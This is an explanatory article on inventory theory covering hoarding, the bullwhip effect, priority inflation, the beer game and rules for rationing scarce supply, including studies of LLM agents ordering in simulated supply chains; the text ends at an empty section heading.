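# Hoarding, bullwhip effects and priority inflation when agents share scarce stocks

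## How units that keep their own stock compete for a shared supply

Shops, hospitals, army battalions and research groups often keep their own stock and refill it from a supply that others also use. A *unit* is any decision-maker, human or AI, that manages its own stock. Inventory theory is the branch of operations research that covers how much each unit should hold and when it should reorder. The problem gets harder when many units draw on the shared supply at once and it cannot cover every request. Units may then ask for more than they need, ask early, or mark ordinary requests as urgent. The *allocator*, whoever divides the supply among them, can then no longer tell where the stock is really needed.

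*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical setting, a Chinese supermarket chain in which one distribution center in Shanghai supplied 73 large stores. Every day, the employees in charge of each store's product categories could see how much of each product remained in their own store and in the distribution center before they placed their orders. Their bonuses depended partly on how often their own products ran out, but not on stock at the other 72 stores. When the center ran low on detergent, an employee who cared only about the home store would have ordered at once, before the others did, whereas one who cared about the whole chain would have ordered less and left the remainder for stores in greater need.

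### Safety stock and the order-up-to level

A unit holds stock because deliveries take time and nobody knows exactly how much customers will want in the meantime. The usual policy is to set a target, the *order-up-to level*, and to return to it with every order. The unit counts the goods on its shelf, adds its *supply line* (goods ordered and not yet received), subtracts what it owes to waiting customers, and orders whatever is missing from the target. The target has two parts:

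order-up-to level = expected demand over the lead time + safety stock

The lead time is the wait between order and delivery. Safety stock is the extra stock a unit keeps in case demand exceeds the average. Willems's *Inventory Basics* (2001), a set of lecture notes, gives the safety stock as z × σ × √L, where σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, L is the number of days the stock has to last, and z is a safety factor that the unit picks. A z of 1.645 prevents a shortage in 95 percent of cycles, and a z of 2 does so in about 98 percent.

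*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which a retailer sells between 0 and 8 units a day, 4 on average. Deliveries take four days, so the retailer expects to sell 4 × 4 = 16 units before today's order arrives. A missing unit costs 1.0 a day and a unit in storage costs 0.5, which makes it cheapest to accept a shortage about one time in three. A margin of 2 units above the expected 16 would be enough for that. But the retailer's own supplier sometimes ran short and delivered late, which called for a larger margin. Joo and colleagues searched over 400 simulated runs of demand and found that the cheapest target for stock on the shelf and on the way was 20 units, a margin of 4. With 9 units on the shelf and 8 on the way, the retailer would order 3 to reach that target.

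The margin doubled even though the retailer was neither greedy nor panicking. Holding extra stock is a sensible response to an unreliable supplier, so a large stockroom does not prove hoarding.

### What a common stock saves

Suppose each unit's demand over the lead time has a standard deviation of 10 and each unit wants a safety factor of 2. A unit that keeps its own stock then needs a margin of 20, so n separate units need 20 × n in total. If the units share one stock, busy weeks at some tend to be offset by quiet weeks at others. The standard deviation of their total demand therefore grows only with the square root of n, and the shared margin is 20 × √n.

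| Units | Safety stock held separately | Safety stock held in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 |
| 16 | 320 | 80 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200 |

Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, found the same saving for the combined cost of storage and shortages. The result assumes that the units' demands are independent, and the saving vanishes when they move in perfect step. An epidemic or a military offensive raises many units' demand together, so a common stock protects least well against the emergencies that units fear most. The result also assumes that extreme demand is rare. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, replaced the normal distribution with one in which very large values are fairly common. The factor of √n then shrinks to n^((α−1)/α), where a lower α means more extremes. They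 cite an estimate of α = 1.2 for book sales at Amazon. At that value, sixteen units that pool their stock would cut their safety stock by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. These calculations also leave out the cost and delay of serving everybody from one place, which are a good reason to keep at least some stock nearby.

### Why a unit still prefers its own shelf

The sixteen units in the table share a margin of 80 in a depot that can deliver at once. If one of them moves 20 to its own shelf, it has the full protection of a separate stock and can still draw on the depot if that runs out. The other fifteen share the remaining 60, but a safety factor of 2 would require 77, so their risk of finding the depot empty rises from about 2 percent to about 6 percent. If three more units do the same, the margin is gone. The twelve that waited then face roughly even odds of a shortage in each cycle, although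 the total stock in the system has not changed.

The unit that takes stock first gets the whole benefit of what it takes and bears almost none of the harm. *Local optimization*, choosing what is best for one's own unit without counting the harm to others, therefore favors keeping a private stock even where a shared one costs far less. It also gives each unit reason to worry that the others will take stock first. Sterman (2020), in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, recalls a cartoon from the Second World War in which a shopper laden with cans tells the store manager confronting her that she is not hoarding, only stocking up before the hoarders arrive.

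Pooling can still work among self-interested parties. In *Stratified pooling games*, Schlicher, Slikker and van Jaarsveld (2018) modeled firms that each keep spare parts for expensive machines and can merge their stocks. They proved that if the firms choose the size of the joint stock optimally, there is always a way to divide the costs so that no firm or group of firms would do better by leaving. But the proof assumes that the firms can agree on how much to stock, who may draw from it and who pays, and that they then keep to the agreement. The sixteen units had no such agreement, and taking stock from the depot cost them nothing.

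### Hoarding, the bullwhip effect and priority inflation

Hoarding, bullwhip effects and priority inflation are different problems, though people often treat them as one. Hoarding concerns the quantity a unit holds, bullwhip effects concern how its orders vary over time, and priority inflation concerns the label it puts on its requests.

*Hoarding* means holding or requesting more than a unit's own need justifies, because the unit expects a shortage or fears rivals. Similarly, *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018), in the United States Code, forbids people to accumulate such materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption". How much is reasonable depends on the risk, which can sometimes be calculated. Joo and colleagues warned an importer that a typhoon might close its port for three days, with a probability of 50 percent. The expected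 loss was 0.5 × 3 days × 4 units a day = 6 units, so a reasonable extra buffer was 6 units. They then let LLM agents (large language models that place the orders themselves each day) run the supply chain under the same warnings. The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed this calculation. Most stocked up even at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port did not supply directly.

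Hoarding also differs from *order inflation*, which is asking for more than one wants because one expects the order to be cut. Bray and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders two weeks' supply. If it hopes to receive only one week's worth, it is misstating its need. The order is honest, but counts as hoarding, if the shop wants the full amount because it expects a shortage next week.

The *bullwhip effect* is a matter of swings. Orders vary more than the demand behind them, and the variation grows with each step up the supply chain, from shop to wholesaler to factory. The usual measure is a ratio:

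bullwhip ratio = variance of orders ÷ variance of demand

A ratio above 1 means the unit passes on more variation than it receives. The ratio can be high without any hoarding. If the retailer that sells 0 to 8 units a day reorders only every fifth day, its supplier receives no orders for four days and then one for about 20 units. The variance of daily demand is 6.7 and that of daily orders is 70.7, a ratio of more than 10, though the retailer never buys more than it has sold. Conversely, a unit can hoard without a high ratio if it raises its target once, keeps the surplus for years and orders quite steadily.

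The bullwhip effect appeared more widespread in a study of firms than in a study of industries. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* covers 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008, and purchases varied more than sales at about two-thirds of them. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) covers whole industries and reports the effect in wholesale trade, but generally not in retail or in most of manufacturing. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth the swings. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Fransoo and Udenio (2021) explain in *The bullwhip effect* that adding up many products and firms hides some of the amplification, and that researchers often have to infer orders from sales and inventories. Many firms also work to suppress the effect, so low amplification may reflect good management even where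 the causes are present.

*Priority inflation* occurs when so many requests carry the top rating that the rating no longer separates urgent requests from ordinary ones. For example, an allocator with 30 items might receive 100 requests for one item each, 20 of them truly urgent. If only the urgent requests carry the top rating, the allocator fills all 20 and has 10 items left for the rest. If 90 requests carry it, including the 20 urgent ones, the allocator can fill only a third of the top-rated requests and has no basis for choosing among them. On average, it fills fewer than 7 of the urgent requests, barely more than the 6 it would fill through a lottery among all 100. This can happen even when nobody asks for too much and orders stay steady.

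### Four causes of the bullwhip effect

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, is the best-known account of what causes the swings. It starts with a retailer that has no bullwhip because four conditions hold: past demand doesn't help predict future demand, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The best order-up-to level is then constant, so each order equals the previous period's demand and the ratio is exactly 1. The paper finds four causes of the bullwhip by dropping these conditions one at a time.

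1. **Demand forecasting.** If a busy week suggests more busy weeks, the retailer replaces what it sold and also raises its target. Lee and colleagues modeled demand as D(t) = d + ρ × D(t−1) + a random shock, where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a rise that carries over to the next period. With ρ at one half, their formula gives a ratio of 1.75 when delivery is immediate and about 2.9 with a delay of four periods. Each firm further up the chain that forecasts from the orders it receives can amplify the swings again.

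2. **Order batching.** Buyers save up their needs to fill a truck or to avoid paperwork. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article for managers, the same three authors cite an estimate by Procter & Gamble that each customer invoice cost between $35 and $75 to process. The swings are worst when many buyers order on the same day and would largely cancel out if suppliers spread the orders evenly over the week.

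3. **Price variation.** A discount makes it worthwhile to buy ahead, and afterwards the buyer orders nothing until the surplus has gone. The manufacturer sees a rush and then silence, while consumers may have bought at a steady rate throughout.

4. **Rationing.** When a supplier cannot fill every order and cuts all of them in proportion, a larger order brings a larger share. Retailers that expect a cut therefore order more than they want. They do so when demand is high and stop when it is low, and this switching on and off is what raises the variance.

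Of the four causes of the bullwhip effect, only rationing requires competing buyers. A retailer that is its supplier's only customer can still change its orders when forecasts change, order by the truckload and wait for discounts, but it has no one to compete with for supply. Rationing is also the cause most closely tied to hoarding, since both can begin with the belief that there will not be enough for everyone.

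Earlier experiments with the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, had traced the swings in orders to players' mistakes. Lee and colleagues agreed that mistakes played a part in the game, but proposed rational decisions as an alternative explanation. The swings appeared in their model even though it assumed that retailers were rational.

### Whether self-interest is enough

In theory, units that look after themselves do not always overstock. *Stock Wars* models one supplier and several retailers, each choosing its reorder point to minimize its own costs. In some settings the cheapest plan for the whole chain is also a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no firm can gain by changing its own policy alone. In others competition is expensive, but the firms usually hold too little stock between them. A likely reason is that each firm ignores how its own stock benefits the others,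 as when a supplier's full warehouse spares its retailers many shortages. *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* finds that selfish choices nearly always lead away from the cheapest plan even with a single supplier and a single retailer, where no other retailer competes for the stock.

Does local optimization alone produce hoarding, the bullwhip effect and priority inflation, or are other conditions needed? Candidate conditions include a real or perceived shortage, rivals who can claim the supply first, an allocation rule that rewards large or urgent-looking requests, long delays between order and delivery, and fear.

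The right remedy for hoarding depends on whether people are acting from calculation or fear. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) describes the lines at gas stations after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, where one driver with a tank three-quarters full waited in a half-mile line. A cap on purchases should shorten the line if such drivers are calculating, but if they are frightened, it may convince them that the shortage is real and bring out more cars.

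## The beer game, played by people and by language models

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the beer game in the 1960s to teach management students. Four players run a supply chain in which a factory sells beer to a distributor, the distributor to a wholesaler, and the wholesaler to a retailer. Each supplier has only one customer, so no player can lose stock to a rival. If orders swing more than demand, competition for a shared supply therefore cannot be the reason.

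### How a game runs

Each week, each player decides only how many cases to order from the station above or, at the factory, how many to brew. First, the player receives beer that the supplier shipped earlier. The player then reads the new order from the station below, ships as much of it as the stock allows and owes the rest as a backlog. Finally, the player places an order. The beer takes at least four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its beer and can brew any amount.

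A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Every station starts with 12 cases. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on, but only the retailer sees this change. The players are not allowed to talk to one another. The prize goes to the team with the lowest total cost across all four stations, so nobody has a reason to protect one station at the expense of the others.

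### What players did after a single change in demand

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989), Sterman collected the records of 48 games over four years. Many of the records contained bookkeeping errors, which left 11 usable games with 44 players, among them MIT students and company executives. For comparison, Sterman searched for the cheapest settings of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. On average, the teams' costs were ten times the rule's.

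The retailers ran low and ordered more, then the wholesalers did, and so on up to the factory. When customers' orders rose by 4 cases a week, the factory's rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. Backlogs were worst between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and stocks overshot to an average peak of 40 cases. Most players blamed events outside the chain, although customer demand had changed only once.

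Sterman proposed that players decide roughly like this:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The order cannot fall below zero, and beer owed to a customer counts as negative stock. The number α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the fraction of the supply line they take into account. A player with β = 0 ignores beer on order until it arrives. Sterman fitted the equation to each player separately, and it explained 71 percent of the variation in orders on average. The mean β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. Costs would have been lowest with α and β both equal to 1.

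The table applies the equation to a retailer who behaves like the average player and whose wholesaler never runs out. Joo and colleagues list the averages as α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and a target of 17, with expected demand moving 36 percent of the way toward the latest sales each week.

| Week | Customers buy | Stock after sales | Already on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
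| 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | 22 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | −7 | 27 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | −7 | 30 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | −6 | 32 | 11 |

In week 9, for example, expected demand has reached 7.3 and the order is 7.3 + 0.26 × (17 + 7 − 0.34 × 27), or about 11. The retailer's orders have risen by 7 cases, while customers' purchases have risen by 4. The wholesaler then has to respond to this larger rise. In the real games, wholesalers did run out, which made the retailers' shortages worse.

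Part of the overshoot is unavoidable. For four weeks the retailer receives 4 cases a week and sells 8, and anyone who wants to rebuild the lost stock must order more than 8 for a while. Players add to the overshoot when they neglect the supply line. Suppose a station is 16 cases short and its player tries to close the whole gap every week. A player who counts the supply line orders 16 extra cases once, while one who ignores it orders 16 extra in each of the four weeks before the first delivery, or 64 in all. A player who counts 34% of the supply line (β = 0.34) orders about 16, 11, 7 and 5 extra, or 38 in total, which is more than twice what the station needs. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. The average player closed only a quarter of the gap each week, which reduced the over-ordering but did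 not eliminate it.

### The same swings when players know the demand

Sterman's players could not know whether the jump from 4 to 8 was the start of a trend, so a sensible player might have raised the forecast and ordered extra. This is one of the four usual causes of the bullwhip effect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this reason for ordering extra by telling all the players that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely, and leaving this on the board throughout the game. Their game already ruled out competing buyers, reasons to order in batches and price changes. Under these conditions the best policy is to pass on each order unchanged once stock is at its target, so the swings should not grow.

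Eleven teams of business students played for 48 weeks, with bonuses that depended on the whole team's costs. The variance of orders grew at 82 percent of the steps from one station to the next. On average, factory orders varied about 5.4 times as much as retail orders, close to the 5.5 in Sterman's games. Knowing the demand does not seem to have reduced the amplification much, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Players cut their orders by an average of 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for each extra case on order. All 44 players gave too little weight to the cases on order. Five teams of logistics professionals did slightly better, with variance growing at 75 percent of the steps, although many of them already knew the game.

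In a second experiment, another 44 students could see the current stock and backlog of every station in their chain. Orders varied less, and the share of steps at which the variance grew fell from 82 to 69 percent, but 42 of the 44 players still underweighted the supply line. Most of the improvement came near the factory. Croson and Donohue suggest that the display let players there see a shortage building downstream and prepare for the orders that would follow.

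Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, examined a version of the game in which customer demand was constant and every player knew it. Even so, 22 percent of the players placed orders more than 25 times as large as that demand. Sterman and Dogan extended the ordering equation so that a player could want a larger stock when supplies ran short, and could order more than was needed to close the gap when deliveries were late. They call the first response hoarding and the second phantom ordering, although beer-game players, unlike industrial buyers who place phantom orders, have no second supplier and cannot cancel. The extended equation fitted the orders better, especially for players who placed extreme orders. No rival could take the beer, so players had no rational reason to hoard it. They suspect that stress from backlogs and late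 deliveries set off the urge to do so.

### Language models at the four stations

Researchers have since replaced the players with LLM agents. Most of these agents also amplify orders, but the latest experiments give conflicting results on whether strong models still do.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, repeated Croson and Donohue's game over 20 weeks with two families of models, each pairing a basic model (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1) with a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5). They ran each line-up 32 times. In every line-up, including those made up entirely of reasoning models, orders fluctuated more toward the factory end of the chain and the agents underweighted the supply line.

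Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small reasoning models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a similar chain adapted from a classroom factory game. The companies could post public messages, had limited cash and lost any sale they could not fill at once. Each model played six games of 12 periods, half of them with a fire at the supplier. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and for the supplier, at the top of the chain, it was 13 to 179 times. Two of the three models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then bought a large lot, although ordering in small amounts cost nothing extra. Their written reasons mentioned both stock and incoming shipments, so forgetting the supply line does not seem to be the main explanation here.

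In the typhoon experiment described earlier, Joo and colleagues tested four larger models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They found no amplification when no storm threatened, as all four models' orders varied less than consumer demand at every station. Terra, Sol and Opus gave their supply line between 47 and 90 percent of the weight they gave their stock, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's players. Sonnet gave its supply line at most 27 percent, and at two of its four stations it ordered more when more goods were on the way.

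Model size may explain why Amar's results differ from those of Joo and colleagues, but the games also differed. Joo and colleagues told every agent the demand distribution and listed the supply line in each day's prompt. Amar gave only the retailer a forecast, so the companies above it in the supply chain had to guess future customer demand from the orders they received.

### Whether the agents beat people

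Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the agents in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They compared several models with Georgia Tech student teams who had played the same game with the same delays and costs. In the abstract, they report costs up to 67 percent lower than the students', which Llama 4 Maverick achieved with a spending cap and live data on customer demand. In the conclusion, they raise the figure to 80 percent, based on a very small model that they call Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the table of costs.

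The table gives average costs over 20 weeks, first without any help and then with one change at a time.

| Model | No help | Told current customer demand | Spending cap | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,758 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 1,236 |

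Four very bad games raised the student teams' average cost to 3,207, which makes most of these results look good by comparison. The median team spent 1,735. There were only 11 teams, after Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth, with a cost of 208,920, as an anomaly. GPT-5 mini without help beat the average but did worse than seven teams. Llama 4 Maverick at its best, with a cost of 1,063, did worse than four. Only the Qwen model has a convincing lead. One team beat it when it had no help, and none did once it had both the cap and the demand data.

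Jiang and colleagues' figures on order variance show a similar pattern. Without shared information, the median variance was between 12 and 23 for the four uniform teams of agents, and 20 and 31 for two groups of human players. The averages were much further apart, at 29 to 58 for the agents and 1,148 and 8,434 for the people, because a few people placed enormous orders. The agents seem to do better mainly because they avoid such extremes, and in an ordinary game they are much closer to people. Fu and Gonzalez also found that human players improved significantly with practice, so a team of beginners is a fairly weak benchmark.

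The other two studies cannot settle this question because neither includes human players. Joo and colleagues compared their models with Sterman's ordering equation, set to the average player's values. In normal weather, costs were 1,284 with the equation and between 618 and 1,051 with the four models. This suggests that the models would beat an average player, but Sterman estimated those values from a weekly game with different demand. Amar plans to have student teams play with the same cards.

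Simple formulas are harder for the models to beat. In Joo and colleagues' game, an order-up-to policy had a cost of 593, lower than any model's. GPT-6.1 Terra's cost was within 4 percent of that figure, while Sonnet's was 77 percent above it. Amar's three models earned less for the whole chain than the scripted policies in five of six comparisons. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a formula that followed recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. A company that already uses such a formula would gain little from these agents in normal conditions, even if they outperform its staff.

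### Model, information or instructions

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most. The supply chain's cost was 70 percent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, a larger difference than any single change to how they ran a model produced. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they replaced all four basic agents with reasoning models, which cut the chain's cost by 35 percent in the DeepSeek family and by 12 percent in the GPT family.

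Replacing only one agent could backfire. When Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning model at the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that station's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. The stronger agent helped the chain only at the retailer. The stations weren't competing with each other, but each agent had the goal of minimizing its own costs, so a more capable agent could do that more effectively while raising costs elsewhere in the chain.

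The studies disagree most about the effect of giving agents more information. Jiang and colleagues let every agent see the stock and backlog of all four stations, and costs fell by 9 to 27 percent in every uniform team. Long and colleagues found that such data helped little and often made the swings worse. Their agents did better when they knew that week's customer demand. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini, whose costs fell by 69 percent, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone.

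A difference in the prompts' wording may explain some of this. When Jiang and colleagues shared the stock data, they also told the agents to use it "to make globally optimal decisions". Without shared data, they told the agents to decide based only on their own local state. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more information from the effect of a broader goal. Separating them would require giving the broader goal to agents that see only their own station.

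Long and colleagues changed the instruction in their game from minimizing total costs to minimizing a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 percent. By their own figures, costs rose 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for the Qwen model, and fell 15 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible.

The spending cap was more dependable and lowered costs for all four models in the table. It limited an agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which prevented huge panic orders. But setting such a cap requires knowing roughly how much customers will buy. Long and colleagues knew this in advance, but a company facing a real surge would not, and a cap based on normal sales could block orders it needs.

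### Different results from identical games

Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with the same customers, prompts and settings. GPT-5 mini's average cost was good, at 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The retailer ordered nearly the same amounts in every run, while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely between runs, and the differences grew over the weeks.

Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a station's orders vary from week to week within one game, while the agent bullwhip concerns how much its orders in the same week vary across repeated games. The agent bullwhip occurs when this variation across games grows from one station to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same station. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand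 could not have caused it.

A mathematical model in the same paper shows how small errors can grow. Each station aims for a stock of *m* times its forecast, but misses this target by a random error. The forecast gives weight λ to the latest order. At each step up the chain, the variance that the error causes grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2mλ + 2m²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With m = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If only the retailer makes errors, and those errors have a variance of 1, they add 2 to the variance of the retailer's orders and at least 2 × 3.3³, or roughly 73, to the variance of the factory's orders. The model allows negative orders, which real stations can't place, so it is a better guide to the mechanism than to the exact size of the swings.

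Long and colleagues tried to cancel out the models' errors by taking the most common of 10 answers, and then of 100, for every order, but the runs still diverged. They conclude that the models had no stable policy for managing stock, which repeated answers cannot supply.

Amar's reruns show how easily variation between repeated games can mislead researchers. GPT-6 Luna played the games with the supplier fire twice, with the same customer demand and no technical failures. In one of them, the bullwhip ratio at the supplier was 8 the first time and 134 the second. The fire made almost no difference to the swings at the factory in the first round of games, but seemed to multiply them by about six in the second. Technical failures also distorted the first-round results for DeepSeek, because 22 of its 288 requests failed and the software recorded each one as a decision to order nothing. Amar concludes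 that three demand patterns are far too few to show how a particular model reacts to a disruption.

### Training on one's own costs

Long and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the game. The model played many simulated games, and training made it more likely to repeat decisions from low-cost games and less likely to repeat those from high-cost games. All four stations used the same trained model, though each still had information only about its own stock and orders. Average costs in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 13 percent of the average cost.

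Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each station on that station's costs alone. Together, these four models did worse than the untrained one. They see this as evidence that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole chain, and in their abstract they credit the success to "system-level supply-chain rewards".

Their description of the experiment suggests another explanation. They tried four kinds of reward and reported the best results, which came from rewarding each decision according to the later costs of the station that made it. The successful and unsuccessful training therefore both used local costs, but in the successful version one model learned from all four stations. It may have learned to order in a way that also works when its neighbors do the same, or it may have benefited from having four times as much experience. The result is encouraging for companies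 that do not want to share their costs, but they would still have to train a common model.

A spending cap gave the untrained Qwen model much of the same stability. It lowered the model's average cost by 22 percent and its worst cost by 45 percent, and reduced the standard deviation to 12 percent of the average.

### When preparation drains the chain

The typhoon experiment tested whether agents can use a warning of a possible shortage. Joo and colleagues replaced the distributor with an importer and placed a port between it and the factory. On day 11 the agents learned that the port had a 50 percent chance of closing on day 17, and on day 15 an update raised this to 70 percent or lowered it to 30. The researchers ran each model on the same 10 patterns of customer demand, with and without the warnings.

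The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains. The increases of 17 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 26 for GPT-6.2 Sol could be due to chance. The increases of 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet are much clearer, because costs rose on all 10 demand patterns. No chain benefited on average, even when the port did close. With the same warnings, a formula that had the importer buy half of the expected loss in advance lowered the chain's average cost slightly, by about 6 across 1,000 simulated demand patterns.

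The formula stopped working when every station followed it. Joo and colleagues let all four stations add a buffer equal to the importer's expected loss. In the run where the risk rose to 70 percent and the port then closed, the retailer's total backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days (one unit owed for one day). The importer's rose from 108 to 147, and the chain's total cost was 78 higher than it would have been without a warning. The retailer and the wholesaler had drawn stock away from the importer just before its own supply stopped.

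Sonnet's chain failed in much the same way. Its wholesaler ordered more before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days. Every agent had instructions to minimize the cost of the whole chain, and each supplier served only one station. The stations still competed for the same goods, because whatever the wholesaler stored early was no longer available to the importer when the port closed.

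## Retailers ordering from a supplier that cannot fill every order

In the *rationing game*, unlike the beer game, several retailers order from one supplier that may not have enough stock to fill every order. Lee and colleagues used this game to explain how rationing can cause the bullwhip effect, but they did not work out how far retailers would inflate their orders or whether the orders would ever settle. Both depend on the *allocation rule*, the announced formula for dividing a short supply among retailers based on their orders.

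Each retailer knows its own need, meaning the quantity that would earn it the most, but often has to guess what the others need. The supplier announces its rule and charges a fixed price. The retailers order simultaneously, and the supplier applies the rule if total orders exceed its stock. A retailer that receives too little loses sales, and one that receives too much has goods it cannot sell. In the basic version the retailers serve separate markets, so they compete for stock but not for customers.

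### Four ways to divide 120 units

Suppose the supplier has 120 units and retailers A, B and C need 30, 50 and 70. They need 150 in total, so the supplier is 30 units short.

The *proportional rule* fills the same fraction of every order, here 120 ÷ 150, or 80 percent. The *linear rule* takes the same number of units off every order, here 10, and a retailer that ordered less than the deduction gets nothing. The *uniform rule* sets a common ceiling and fills every order below it in full. The ceiling here is 45, because 30 units for A and 45 for each of the other two retailers add up to 120. The *lexicographic rule* ranks the retailers in advance and fills their orders in that sequence until the stock runs out.

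| Rule | A needs 30 | B needs 50 | C needs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24 | 40 | 56 |
| Linear | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Uniform | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Lexicographic (A, then B, then C) | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Suppose a supplier has 120 units and retailers A, B and C need 30, 50 and 70. Under the proportional rule, the supplier fills the same percentage of every order, so the retailers receive 24, 40 and 56 if they order what they need. Bakal, Erkip and Güllü (2011), in *Value of supplier's capacity information in a two-echelon supply chain*, describe this rule as one of the most common in practice and probably the most intuitive, since it sends more to those who order more. For the same reason, a retailer can get more by inflating its order. If C orders 112 while A and B order honestly, orders total 192 and the supplier fills 62.5 percent of each. C then receives its full 70, while A's delivery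 drops from 24 to about 19 and B's from 40 to about 31.

Under the linear rule, C does not have to inflate its order as much. If it orders 85, the total rises to 165 and the deduction from each order rises to 15, so C gets 70, A gets 15 and B gets 35. Under the uniform rule, C gets 45 whether it orders 70, 112 or 1,000.

### Orders with no resting point

A and B have the same reason to exaggerate as C. The next table shows what happens if, in each round, every retailer orders the amount that would have brought it exactly what it needs, given the others' previous orders. Deliveries under the proportional rule are rounded.

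| Round | Proportional: orders of A, B, C | Deliveries | Linear: orders of A, B, C | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30, 50, 70 | 24, 40, 56 | 30, 50, 70 | 20, 40, 60 |
| 1 | 40, 71, 112 | 21, 38, 60 | 45, 65, 85 | 20, 40, 60 |
| 2 | 61, 109, 156 | 23, 40, 57 | 60, 80, 100 | 20, 40, 60 |
| 3 | 88, 155, 238 | 22, 39, 59 | 75, 95, 115 | 20, 40, 60 |

After three rounds, the supplier has orders for 481 units under the proportional rule and 285 under the linear rule, although the retailers need only 150. Deliveries have barely changed under the proportional rule. They have not changed at all under the linear rule, because each retailer orders 15 more units each round and the deduction from each order also grows by 15. Yet a retailer that stopped inflating its orders would receive less. If C went back to ordering 70 units while A and B kept their third-round orders, C would receive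 about 27 units under the proportional rule.

The rounds never end because 120 units cannot meet 150 units of need. Some retailer always receives less than it wants, and under either rule it can get more by ordering more. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that the game may therefore have no Nash equilibrium under either rule. In that case, a retailer can justify any order above its need.

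An equilibrium can still exist when a retailer is unsure whether supply will fall short. C's order for 112 is safe only if the others order enough to trigger rationing. If A and B turn out to need 4 units each, the supplier delivers all 112, and C has 42 more than it wanted. That risk limits exaggeration, and it disappears once everyone knows that supply is short. Similarly, Bakal and colleagues find that when retailers know the supply and ordering costs nothing extra, there is one equilibrium if supply exceeds total need and none if supply is less than total need.

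Limiting order size is one solution. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Allocation with demand competition*, studied two retailers and found that the proportional, uniform and lexicographic rules all have an equilibrium when neither retailer may order more than the supplier's whole capacity. With this limit in the example, B and C both order the maximum of 120 and A orders 80. The supplier fills 37.5 percent of each order, delivering 30 units to A and 45 each to B and C. These are the same shares as under the uniform rule, but the supplier has received orders for 320 units and cannot tell from them that C needs more than B.

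### Why the uniform rule makes honesty safe

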